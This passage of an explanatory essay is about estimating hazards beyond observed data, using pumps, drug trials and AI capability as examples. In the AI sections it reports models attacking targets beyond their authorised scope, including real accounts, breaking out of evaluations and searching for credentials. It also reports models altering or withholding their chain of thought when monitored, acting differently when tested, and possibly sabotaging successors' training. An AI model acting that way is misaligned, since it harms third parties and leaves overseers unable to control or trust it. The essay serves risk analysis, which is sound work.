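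Jackson also shows how to enter a judgement as if it were data. An expert might believe that about 72% of patients alive 40 years after diagnosis will survive another year, and be fairly sure the figure is between 70% and 75%. That belief is equivalent to observing 1,000 such patients. A range of 63% to 80% is equivalent to observing only 100. The engineer can translate her beliefs in the same way. A best guess of 20 failures per 1,000 unit-years at load 8, with a 95% range from 10 to 34, is equivalent to observing about 10 failures in 500 unit-years. If she doesn't think she knows as much as someone who had watched pumps run at load 8 for 500 unit-years, her range is too narrow.

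The standard software would not give her the same protection at load 8, because it treats covariates as a Cox model does and loosens only the assumption about time. To get that protection, she would have to let the slope with load vary beyond load 4. With no data there, her assumption about how quickly the slope can vary would determine the width of the interval. Similarly, Jackson notes that the exact amount of uncertainty over time depends on where the analyst puts the knots.

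### When to trust a mechanism beyond its data

All the ranges so far are wide because they are based on little knowledge of why the event happens. Understanding the mechanism well can justify a much narrower range. Pfister and Bühlmann contrast using a laboratory measurement of the gravitational constant to predict the energy needed to launch a rocket with applying the results of a drug trial in adults to infants, when nobody fully understands how the drug works. Unlike the drug extrapolation, the rocket prediction resembled many extrapolations that had already succeeded, because physicists had tested the law of gravity over an enormous range of masses and distances before anyone launched a rocket.

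Equations in survival analysis rarely have a mechanism behind them either. Jackson writes that analysts generally choose the Weibull, log-logistic and similar models because they are mathematically convenient and available in software. He adds that extrapolations from these models are unreliable unless a plausible mechanism supports the form. Different mechanisms can also produce exactly the same curve. Jackson shows this for the mixture cure model, whose survival curve levels off above zero. The curve is the same whether some patients are cured and the rest remain at risk, or every patient's hazard gradually falls to zero.

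Knowing how a treatment works is more helpful. Patients in the other arm of the head and neck cancer trial also received cetuximab, a drug that strengthens the effect of radiotherapy. Earlier researchers had argued that cetuximab's effect on the hazard should disappear by about six years, since both treatments act mainly when most of the cancer deaths occur. The drug would add an estimated 1.1 years of life over 20 years if its effect continued unchanged, or 0.8 years if the effect faded between years five and six. The five-year trial could not distinguish these two cases, so the reason to prefer the lower estimate is medical knowledge of how the treatments work.

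A mechanism is more credible if it also makes predictions that people can check within the observed range. Zivich and colleagues suggest running the mathematical model where data exist and comparing the results, though they acknowledge that agreement there does not validate the model outside that range. The check is most useful if the mechanism predicts something that the analyst did not use to fit the curve.

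Suppose the engineer learns that bearing failures should rise with the cube of the load, while other failures do not depend on load. A hazard of 1 + x³/16 failures per 1,000 unit-years fits her data almost as well as the log-linear model does, and it gives 33 at load 8. Fit alone does not favor this equation over the earlier five, but it also implies that worn bearings caused about 6% of the failures at load 1, 33% at load 2, 63% at load 3 and 80% at load 4. She can check this by opening the 110 failed pumps. If she finds worn bearings in the same proportion at every load, the mechanism is wrong, even if the equation fits the failure rates well.

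If the proportions match, she has much better reason to believe the estimate of 33 than the log-linear model's 38, even though the numbers are close. The estimate still omits any kind of failure that starts only above load 4, such as a bent shaft. A strength calculation could rule out a bent shaft, but only if someone thinks to check for it.

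## Estimate the hazard of AI at capability levels never deployed

The covariate here is capability, on whatever scale ranks how much AI systems can do, and the observed range ends at the most capable model that people have already used. A customer could have run a pump at load 8, although none had, but using today's AI models for longer adds no exposure beyond the top of their capability range. The gap is therefore structural until somebody deploys a more capable model. That deployment adds exposure at the new model's level, but higher levels remain unobserved.

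### Capability as a covariate

A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, so an estimate of its hazard has to cover the period before public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The developer's own runs count as exposure, but only under test conditions.

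Testing also determines which models enter the record. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the company withheld it because it did not stay well enough within its authorised scope or report accurately on its own work. Deployed models have passed such tests, so their record is weak evidence about an equally capable model that would have failed. The engineer had the same problem when she gave away a pump because it had begun to rattle.

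Capability also seldom changes alone. From one model to the next, a developer may change the training, safeguards and monitoring, and customers may assign longer tasks and grant more access. An analyst with only a few models cannot separate these effects from the effect of capability, so a hazard ratio "for capability" will include all of them. If the next developer spends less on safeguards, the ratio from earlier models won't apply, even if capability rises by the same amount.

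### What a record without a catastrophe can bound

The catastrophe here is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It has never happened, so we cannot learn from the data how its hazard depends on capability, just as we could not with pumps that never failed. The data give only the 3/n bound, which applies only to the capability levels and uses that people have already tried.

Even there, the bound is loose. Suppose people have used advanced AI models widely for four years without a catastrophe. If the unit is the whole world, n is 4 and the bound is 0.75 catastrophes a year, which allows a 53% chance of at least one in the next year. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't tighten the bound. With N conversations a year, the bound per conversation is tiny, 3/(4N), but over the next N conversations it adds up to 0.75 again. If people hold twice as many conversations next year,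 the bound for that year rises to 1.5.

The four years also cover a succession of models. If the most capable one has been in use for three months, the upper bound from its own record is 12 catastrophes a year. Almost everyone has good reasons to think the hazard is far lower, but those reasons come from what people know about the models, not from three months without a catastrophe. Even if the hazard never falls as capability rises, the older models' longer record puts no upper bound on the newest model's hazard.

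### Two ways to continue the curve

People who argue that AI has been safe so far and will be safe at the next capability level extend the hazard curve as a flat line, much as a random forest would. Those who argue that the hazard rises steeply extend it as an exponential or something steeper. Data from deployed systems are not enough to tell which is right, so each side needs other grounds for its claim.

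The best case for the flat line is that protection can improve as fast as the danger grows. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned with its developers' and users' intentions than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model. The company ran both through a simulation of its own internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 by Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.31 to 0.70, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. The measured rate of misbehaviour fell as capability rose, as someone who expects a flat or falling hazard would predict.

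Socket notes that flags for searching out credentials, such as passwords, became more frequent even as the total fell. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes in training, so expecting the next model to improve too assumes that the company will keep finding changes that work. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

The hazard could rise steeply with capability because a model that cannot break out of a computer system does little harm outside it, whatever it is trying to do. The hazard could therefore be close to zero throughout the observed range and climb quickly once models gain that ability, as it would for a pump whose shaft bends only above a certain load.

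Some abilities do appear that abruptly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. An upper bound on GPT-6 Astra's success rate based on GPT-5.6 Sol's results would have been far too low.

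Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of that result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small, and no human defenders were watching it. An error in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. More importantly, a model would have to do more than break into a network to cause a catastrophe. It would have to attempt this without authorisation, get past real safeguards and do irreversible damage. So although the jump at Zero Energy is good evidence that a hazard could rise suddenly, it is weak evidence that the hazard of catastrophe has done so.

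### Gan's hazard model

A model by the economist Li Gan has room for both arguments. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly hazard of catastrophe and a limit on how long development is delayed. Capability is an index F. It is 0 for a model that fully automates software engineering and 1 for AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, a developer goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The hazard at time t is

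λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the monthly hazard of having a model of capability F in operation, which Gan calls state hazard. The second term is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In this term, k(F) is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and dF/dt is the rate of gain. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to it halves both kinds of hazard. Pessimists argue that h and k rise steeply with capability, while optimists argue that S grows quickly.

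Gan chooses h and k so that the two terms together follow a simple curve. Along the full-speed path, and after allowing for the safety research that the developer does anyway, the cumulative hazard per unit of capability is

b × exp(κF), with κ = 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.2.

This density triples over each half of the scale, so the second half carries three times the cumulative hazard of the first. The total cumulative hazard then determines the constant b. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386, with 0.347 in the first half of the scale and 1.040 in the second.

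None of these inputs comes from data on catastrophes. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed the share of hazard in the second half, and writes of the scenario's numbers, "They are not estimates." In the scenario, the start of the scale is still to come, so the observed range ends at or below F = 0 and every value of the density is an extrapolation.

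#### Vary the form

The hazard curves in the table are all exponential, but they differ in how much more hazard the second half has than the first. The third column fixes the cumulative hazard of the first half at 0.1, and the fourth fixes the total risk at 75%.

| Hazard in the second half, as a multiple of the first | κ | Total risk, if the first half carries 0.1 | Risk in the first half, if the total is 75% |
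|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18% | 50% |
| 3 (Gan) | 2.2 | 33% | 29% |
| 9 | 4.4 | 63% | 13% |

Suppose a developer reaches the middle of the scale without a catastrophe. If the cumulative hazard over the first half is 0.1 in every row, the probability of this outcome is 90% in every row. The outcome is then no evidence about which row is right, and the total risk could still be 18% or 63%. If instead the total risk is 75% in every row, the probability of a safe first half is 50% for the flat curve, 71% for the middle one and 87% for the steepest. A safe first half is then 1.7 times as probable under the steepest curve as under the flat one, so it slightly favours the curve with the most risk remaining in the second half.

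How steeply the hazard rises also depends on whether it is measured per unit of capability or per month. Per unit of capability, it rises ninefold from one end of Gan's scale to the other. Per month, it rises about 255-fold, from 0.0047 to 1.20, because capability is growing 28 times as fast by the end. Half of the capability gain and three quarters of the hazard fall in the last three months. A plot of the hazard against calendar time would show a long period of low hazard and then a sudden rise, while a plot against F would show a moderate curve.

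The estimate also depends on where the hazard curve ends. Gan's baseline counts no hazard after F = 1, for example because AI that is still under control at that point could help align its successors. If the same exponential continued to F = 1.5, the total risk would be about 99%.

#### The effect on Gan's conclusions

Gan's main results concern safety research, and some depend less on κ than one might expect. The scenario caps the monthly hazard at 0.0492. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times that cap. Safety research has to bring it down to the cap within 30 months (18 months of full-speed development plus 12 months of permitted delay). Gan shows that this is impossible if research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes.

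If the cap and the 75% total stay the same, that threshold becomes 0.44 with a flat density and 0.66 when the second half has nine times the hazard of the first. The threshold moves so little because safety knowledge reduces hazard exponentially. The steeper curve multiplies the final hazard by 1.8, but about two and a half more months of research at the fastest possible rate would offset that increase.

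The total hazard matters more. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. These figures cover different events and periods, so they can't be compared directly with the 75%, but they give a sense of how much informed people disagree. A 5% risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.051, about 1/27 of the 1.386 for a 75% risk.

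Gan reports that a lower total leaves the thresholds unchanged, because Gan lowers the cap in the same proportion, to about 0.0018 a month for a total of 5%. If a regulator kept the cap at 0.0492, the threshold would fall from 0.57 to about 0.11. The scenario therefore helps a regulator who wants the strictest cap that the permitted delay allows, but a regulator who has already chosen a cap needs to know the level of the hazard, which the scenario assumes.

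The split between state and step hazard is equally hard to check. Gan assumes that each contributes half. Halving the speed of progress doubles the time spent at each capability level, which doubles the state hazard but leaves the step hazard unchanged. If the extra time brought no extra safety knowledge, this would raise the 75% risk to 87.5%. The risk would stay at 75% if all the hazard came from steps, and reach 94% if it all came from states. Whether slowing down is wise then depends on how much safety research gets done in the extra time. Even a complete history of one full-speed development would not reveal the split, because it would show each capability level at only one speed.

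#### Papers that reuse the calibration

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, also published in November 2026, Gan uses the same takeoff model to examine how long two rival countries could sustain a mutual pause in AI development. One table labels each input as a target from the AI Futures Project, an assumption, or a value fitted to those targets. It lists the 75% as a target and the share of hazard in the second half as an assumption. Gan treats 75% here as the upper end of a range, also reports results for 25%, and again writes that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Companion papers cover how computing power is divided between customers and research, and racing among developers within one country.

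Several of these papers reuse the same judgement (75%) or the same assumption (κ = 2 ln 3). This makes the papers easy to compare but adds no evidence about the hazard.

*Agreements Have a Clock* makes a new assumption about the hazard at the edge of the data. The second country starts slightly below the scale's lower end, at F = −0.058, and Gan sets its hazard to zero until it reaches 0. Extending the exponential below 0 would give a density at −0.058 only 12% lower than at 0. A record without catastrophes is consistent with either zero hazard or a small positive one, so it gives no reason to put a threshold at exactly 0.

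The form also affects the policy results. In the baseline calibration, a monthly cap on risk lowers the leading country's probability of catastrophe but raises the world's if the other country keeps racing. The cap slows the leader late in the period, when its rival can catch up at high capability. How much harm this does depends partly on how much hazard lies near the top of the scale, which κ determines. A government should therefore not treat this result as a general objection to caps until someone has repeated the calculation with flatter and steeper curves.

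### What experts can add

The data don't cover the target capability levels, so outside information has to come from people who understand the systems. In 2025, researchers asked experts to judge AI-enabled cyber risk, and the experts' uncertainty grew at capability levels that no model had yet reached, as it should in a careful estimate. Unlike a fitted line's interval, an expert's range can allow for the curve bending or for a new kind of attack. Nobody could check whether the experts widened their ranges enough, because there were no outcomes at those levels yet.

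Even well-informed people can underestimate AI progress. AISI designed the Zero Energy network to be its hardest test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two models released that year solved it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept revising them upwards. The set-up error makes the Zero Energy miss look somewhat worse than it was, but all the forecasts erred in the same direction.

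AISI was forecasting capability, which is easier to forecast than hazard because anyone can check the result by running the test. Estimating the hazard of the next AI model requires forecasting both how capable it will be and the hazard at that level, and errors in the first forecast carry over into the second. Suppose a developer at the start of Gan's scale expects its next model to reach F = 0.1, but it reaches 0.3. With Gan's κ, the density at the new level is 1.55 times what the developer expected. The cumulative hazard is 3.8 times as high, because the developer has crossed three times as much of the scale. A range of expert judgements about "the next model" should therefore be wider than a range about a fixed capability level, and anyone who collects such judgements should ask for the two forecasts separately.

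### Lesser incidents as a test

The record contains no catastrophes, but it does contain smaller failures, which researchers can provoke safely. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports how often successive OpenAI models attacked targets outside the scope of their task. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Every action was simulated, and GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards were off so that the researchers could see what it would attempt without them.

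GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. The predicted rate for a model as far beyond Astra as Astra is beyond Sol depends on the scale on which the two steps are equal. Three of the scales in the table are the link functions that Draper and others tried on the O-ring data.

| Scale on which the step repeats | Predicted rate after one more step |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | 52% |
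| Probit | 67% |
| Logit | 72% |
| Complementary log-log | 84% |
| Logarithm of the rate | 135% |

All five scales fit the two observations perfectly. The analyst can reject the last prediction without any data, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. The other four predictions range from about half of all runs to five in six.

Data from an earlier model, GPT-5.5, do not help much. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in a smaller set of tests. A rate of zero has a finite value only on the first scale. The two steps on that scale are 6.3 and 22.9 percentage points, so the curve bends upwards. If the third step is also 16.6 points larger than the one before it, the next rate is 69%.

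These figures also leave out sampling error. If, for example, the two percentages came from 3 and 14 attacks in 48 runs each, the 95% interval for the logit-scale prediction would run from 32% to 93%. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, it would run from 60% to 81%. This narrower interval excludes the 52% from the first row only because its calculation assumes that the logit scale is correct.

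#### A series with three points

One of OpenAI's measurements allows a small test of the scales. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other programs can read this chain of thought for signs of trouble. OpenAI measured how often each model could alter its chain of thought when instructed to. For reasoning of moderate length, Financial Express reports rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

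An analyst with only the first two figures could have predicted the third in the same five ways. A straight line, which adds the same number of percentage points again, gives 31%, the probit gives 56%, the logit 68%, the complementary log-log 83%, and the logarithm of the rate 152%. The true figure lies between the probit and logit predictions and is about twice the straight-line prediction.

This is modest evidence for S-shaped curves, which predict that the next rate of simulated attacks will be 67% to 72%. However, it is a single series, and it measures what a model can do when asked, whereas the models carried out the simulated attacks without authorisation. Developers try to reduce such behaviour, so it may not follow the same curve. By contrast, the number of flags from OpenAI's coding simulation fell from 73 to 34. Extrapolating one more step gives −5 flags on a linear scale and 16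 on a log scale.

The chain-of-thought results also bear on whether people would notice an incident. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. Some successful simulated attacks came with no written reasoning. If incidents become harder to detect as capability rises, the recorded rate will rise more slowly than the true rate, or even fall, and the analyst will underestimate the slope. Monitors that check a model's actions would limit this error, but they may also miss incidents that look like ordinary work.

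#### How much depends on the test

The 29.2% also depends on the test conditions. When AISI's researchers stated explicitly that anything they had not listed was out of scope, Astra's rate fell substantially, though it still attacked occasionally. The wording of the instructions is therefore also a covariate. The rate is lower than in the test for a customer who gives clearer instructions or has the standard safeguards on, and may be higher for one who gives vaguer instructions.

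According to Help Net Security, AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that the environment was not real. This could bias the results in either direction, since a model might attack more readily if it thinks the targets are imaginary, or hold back if it suspects it is being tested. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier real incidents, AISI concluded that Astra could attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

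One of those earlier incidents happened while AISI was comparing two simulated networks, with seven models and 122 runs. Some of the models acted against real people and accounts outside the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos was responsible for 17 of the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The researchers traced all 19 to "a few connected behaviors". If the 19 actions were independent events, the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 23%. If there were only three independent events, the standard error would be 58%, the same as for the engineer's three failed pumps. Estimating the number of separate causes should therefore come before fitting a curve to incident counts.

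#### The next model

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so the prediction for the next model now applies to a real one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those with long, independent tasks. If AISI's measure had also changed little, the rate would have stayed near 29%, below all the predictions in the table.

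The equal scores do not establish that the rise has stopped. They come from OpenAI's evaluations, not AISI's simulation, and the two had shown changes in opposite directions for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, so equal scores are weaker evidence of equal behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra may also be less than a full step beyond GPT-6 Astra. The capability scale has no agreed unit, and newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new model's gain in hacking ability moderate.

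#### From incidents to catastrophe

Suppose the analyst chooses the logit and expects a rate of 72%. That is 2.5 times Astra's rate, but the hazard of catastrophe need not rise 2.5 times. An eroded O-ring destroyed a shuttle only if the joint's second seal also failed. Similarly, an attack leads to catastrophe only if the model gets past safeguards and monitoring and the damage spreads beyond what people can repair. If the probabilities of these two events each doubled with the same step in capability, the hazard would rise about tenfold. If better monitoring instead cut the probability of getting past safeguards and monitoring to a tenth, and the other probability did not change, the hazard would fall by three quarters. The simulated attacks provide no data on either probability.

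This calculation also assumes that a catastrophe would begin with a kind of failure that people have already seen. AISI built its simulations from earlier incidents and believes that the method could find many related failures. But it also writes that fully assessing a model requires spotting failures that no earlier model has had, and calls this an urgent and open technical question. A failure that first becomes possible at the next capability level would have a rate of zero in every test so far, whichever scale the analyst used.

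## Report the estimate and widen the observed range in steps

An analyst who estimates a hazard outside the observed range usually gives the result to someone else, who decides whether to ship the pump or release the AI model. If that person sees only one number and one interval, they can't tell that there are no data at the target. A fuller report takes little extra work, because the analyst has already produced most of its contents.

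### A specimen report

Suppose a company has run AI coding agents at levels 40, 50 and 60 of a capability index and wants to know how often an agent at level 75 would take an unauthorised action. The figures are fictional, and the hazards are in incidents per 1,000 agent-hours.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 40,000 agent-hours at each of levels 40, 50 and 60, with 3, 6 and 12 incidents |
| Estimate inside the range | 0.30 at level 60 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.52) |
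| Distance to the target | 15 points above the highest level tested, or three quarters of the width of the observed range |
| Models and their estimates at level 75 | Levels off at 0.4: 0.38 (0.14 to 0.40). Straight line: 0.44 (0.18 to 0.70). Log-linear: 0.85 (0.23 to 3.1). Log hazard linear in the square of the level: 1.2 (0.25 to 5.6) |
| Fit | Log-likelihoods within 0.11 of one another |
| Bounds | At least 0.17, with 95% confidence, if the hazard never falls as the level rises. No upper bound on that assumption alone |
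| Outside information | Two security specialists, asked before anyone fitted a model, expected the hazard to grow by a factor of 1 to 4 per ten points. This gives 0.30 to 2.4 |
| What would invalidate all this | Wider access to tools, weaker monitoring, or a kind of incident that did not occur at level 60 |
| Next test | 40,000 supervised agent-hours at level 65, where the models predict 13 to 18 incidents |

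The estimate for level 60 comes first because it is the only one the company can check against what happened. The reader can use the other estimates without picking a model. A limit of 0.1 incidents per 1,000 agent-hours would rule out level 75, because even the lower bound for that level is above the limit. For a limit of 1, the report should state that the data are not enough to determine whether level 75 meets it.

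### Faults a reviewer can find

The company could instead have written that the hazard at level 75 is 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.23 to 3.1. The arithmetic is correct, but the sentence reports only one model and one interval, and it omits that testing stopped at level 60. A reviewer with the three incident counts can refit the data in a few minutes using the square of the level, which raises the upper limit from 3.1 to 5.6.

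Other faults are harder to see:

- The analyst gives a hazard ratio without the baseline hazard it multiplies.
- The observed range covers each covariate separately, which hides combinations that never occurred.
- The sample size is a number of units, with no exposure or event counts.
- The alternative models all have nearly the same shape.
- A record contains no incidents, but nobody explains how anyone would have noticed one.

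### Test the next level first

New data just beyond the observed range can narrow the range of estimates. The engineer fitted five models to her pumps at loads 1 to 4. Their predictions differ by a factor of 52 at load 8, but only by a factor of two at load 5, where they range from 5.8 to 11.8 failures per 1,000 unit-years. If she ran pumps at load 5 for 10,000 unit-years, she would expect between 58 and 118 failures, enough to rule out some of the models. She could then refit the rest and move to load 6.

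She also doesn't need to start with 10,000 unit-years. The most pessimistic of the five models predicts about 0.01 failures if ten pumps run for a month. If several failed, she would know at once that all five models were wrong, and she would have lost only a few pumps.

### Dose escalation

Drug developers use the same procedure when they first give a new drug to people. At that point they have data only from animals, so even the lowest human dose is an extrapolation. To set the starting dose for healthy volunteers, the US Food and Drug Administration's default method takes the highest dose that caused no harmful effects in animals, converts it to a human equivalent by body surface area, and divides by at least ten.

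A trial in London in 2006 showed that a low starting dose is not enough. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that activates immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, which converts to about 16 mg/kg in humans, so the default method would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg. The researchers started at 0.1 mg/kg. Six men received the drug about ten minutes apart, and all six developed a severe immune reaction that damaged several organs. They survived with intensive care. The reaction began within about 90 minutes, so dosing one man and waiting until the next day would probably have spared the other five.

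European guidance now recommends this kind of staggering. The first person in each group to receive the drug is called a sentinel, and the others wait until an early reaction would have had time to appear. A single sentinel can reveal only a very common harm, since a sentinel facing a 10% risk will be fine nine times out of ten.

Cancer trials often use a stopping rule called the 3+3 design. Three patients receive a dose, and doctors watch for severe side effects, usually for three or four weeks. If none has one, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of them has one. If two or more patients at a dose have severe side effects, escalation stops. The percentage increases typically shrink as the dose rises, so a trial that starts at 1 mg might continue with 2, 3.3, 5, 7 and 9.3 mg.

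If the true risk of a severe side effect at some dose is p, the probability that the trial moves up from it is

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is affected. The second is the chance that exactly one of the first three is affected and none of the next three is.

| True risk of a severe side effect | Probability of moving to a higher dose |
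|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

A dose that harms half of patients still passes about one time in six. Three unaffected patients give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the risk, which is enough to decide whether to treat three more people but much too weak to approve the drug. Later trials with hundreds or thousands of patients provide the rest of the evidence.

### Rules for carrying evidence between AI models

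AI developers must also decide when evidence from one level still applies at the next. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives them one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. For each kind of risk separately, the chapter reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one.

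The older model must have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or have passed a full risk assessment that its developer reported to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about it, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
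2. It scores no higher than the older model on any relevant benchmark. Minor increases are allowed if they do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference, for example in its design, behaviour, safeguards or access to tools, could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

Developers must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the conditions hold, they don't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that they may not have to publish summaries of their safety documents.

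The second condition assumes monotonicity, meaning that more capability never lowers the hazard. The third covers other differences between the models, but only those the developer knows about. The developer can therefore apply evidence from one model to equal or weaker models but hardly at all to stronger ones, which is sensible. The chapter does not expressly stop a developer from using each new model as the reference for the next, which may be a gap. Ten minor increases of 3% would compound to 34%. Measuring every increase from the last model that outside evaluators tested would close this gap.

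The chapter also requires developers to provide some of what the specimen contains: a justification for accepting the risks, their safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But Samwald and colleagues accept a risk estimate as vague as "moderate", so a developer can comply without showing how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

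Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to rely on a model's test results only up to a fixed increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to reach a given performance without any improvement in training methods. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months. It aimed for tests that would give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that just missed the warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a third short of that level.

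The factor of six did not last. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not design its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its methods, and that it relied on rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improve fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

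The fourfold trigger remained in force until 2026. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Below both limits, the policy required no further testing unless the responsible officer asked for it. If a model was just below a dangerous threshold, the officer could restrict the next step to less than fourfold, much as cancer trials shrink their steps.

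The rule used a fixed step in effective compute, but how much the hazard rises over that step depends on how hazard scales with compute. If the hazard is proportional to effective compute, a model just under the trigger has almost four times the hazard of the last one assessed. If the hazard grows with the square of effective compute, it has almost sixteen times as much.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the number with a judgement. Under version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For models used internally, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30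 days if certain risks significantly exceed those of the models already analysed.

| Rule | How far evidence may travel | What happens beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, 2025 | To a model with no higher benchmark scores, apart from minor increases | The exemptions no longer apply |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Less than fourfold in effective compute, for up to three months | New tests for dangerous capabilities |
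| Anthropic, 2025 | Less than fourfold in effective compute, or six months of other improvements | Comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Until Anthropic judges a public model significantly more capable | Published analysis of that model's risks |

A developer using judgement can catch a model that gains a dangerous ability from a small increase in compute, while one following a fourfold rule would miss it. But outsiders can't check whether a developer has applied "significantly" consistently. A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping a numerical limit and using judgement only to tighten it.

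### How much exposure a new level needs

The count of event-free hours starts again from zero at each new level. By the 3/n rule, establishing an upper bound of 1 incident per 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours without an incident. If incidents occur, establishing the same bound takes longer.

| Incidents during the test | Hours for a bound of 1 per 1,000 hours | Hours for a bound of 1 per 10,000 hours | Hours for a bound of 1 per million hours |
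|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 | 6.3 million |

The tester should fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose the true hazard is exactly 1 per 10,000 hours. A 30,000-hour test that passes only if no incident occurs then has a 5% chance of passing. If the tester extends the test to 47,000 hours whenever exactly one incident has occurred, and passes it if there is no second incident, the chance of passing rises to almost 8%.

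A hazard at the bound would also cause three incidents on average during the 30,000 hours, so anyone who plans such a test has to be willing to accept them.

### When steps do not help

Small steps are most useful if the hazard rises gradually. If it jumps between two levels, results from the lower one give no warning, as with GPT-6 Astra's sudden success on AISI's simulated network. Stepping up still limits how many units are exposed to the higher hazard, if only a few are exposed at first. This is easy to do with pumps. With AI, a developer can limit access to a few vetted users and widen it as monitoring results come in, which Samwald and colleagues list among their examples of safety measures. However, the developer cannot choose the size of a capability step as precisely as a doctor chooses a dose, because nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be before training it.

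Each step also has to leave enough time for harm to appear before the next one begins. A company could collect 30,000 agent-hours in 30 hours by running 1,000 agents at once. If harm takes 30 days on average to come to light, with exponentially distributed delays, only about 2% of the incidents caused during the run would be visible by the end of it. The real upper bound would be about 49 times as high as the one from the 3/n rule. Waiting another 90 days without running any more agents would bring about 95% of the incidents to light, so the company needs a minimum waiting period as well as a minimum number of agent-hours. Some harms could take much longer to appear. For example, one threat in the 2026 policy is that AI systems inside a company manipulate the training of their successors, or the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. This sabotage might not cause visible damage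 until several models later.

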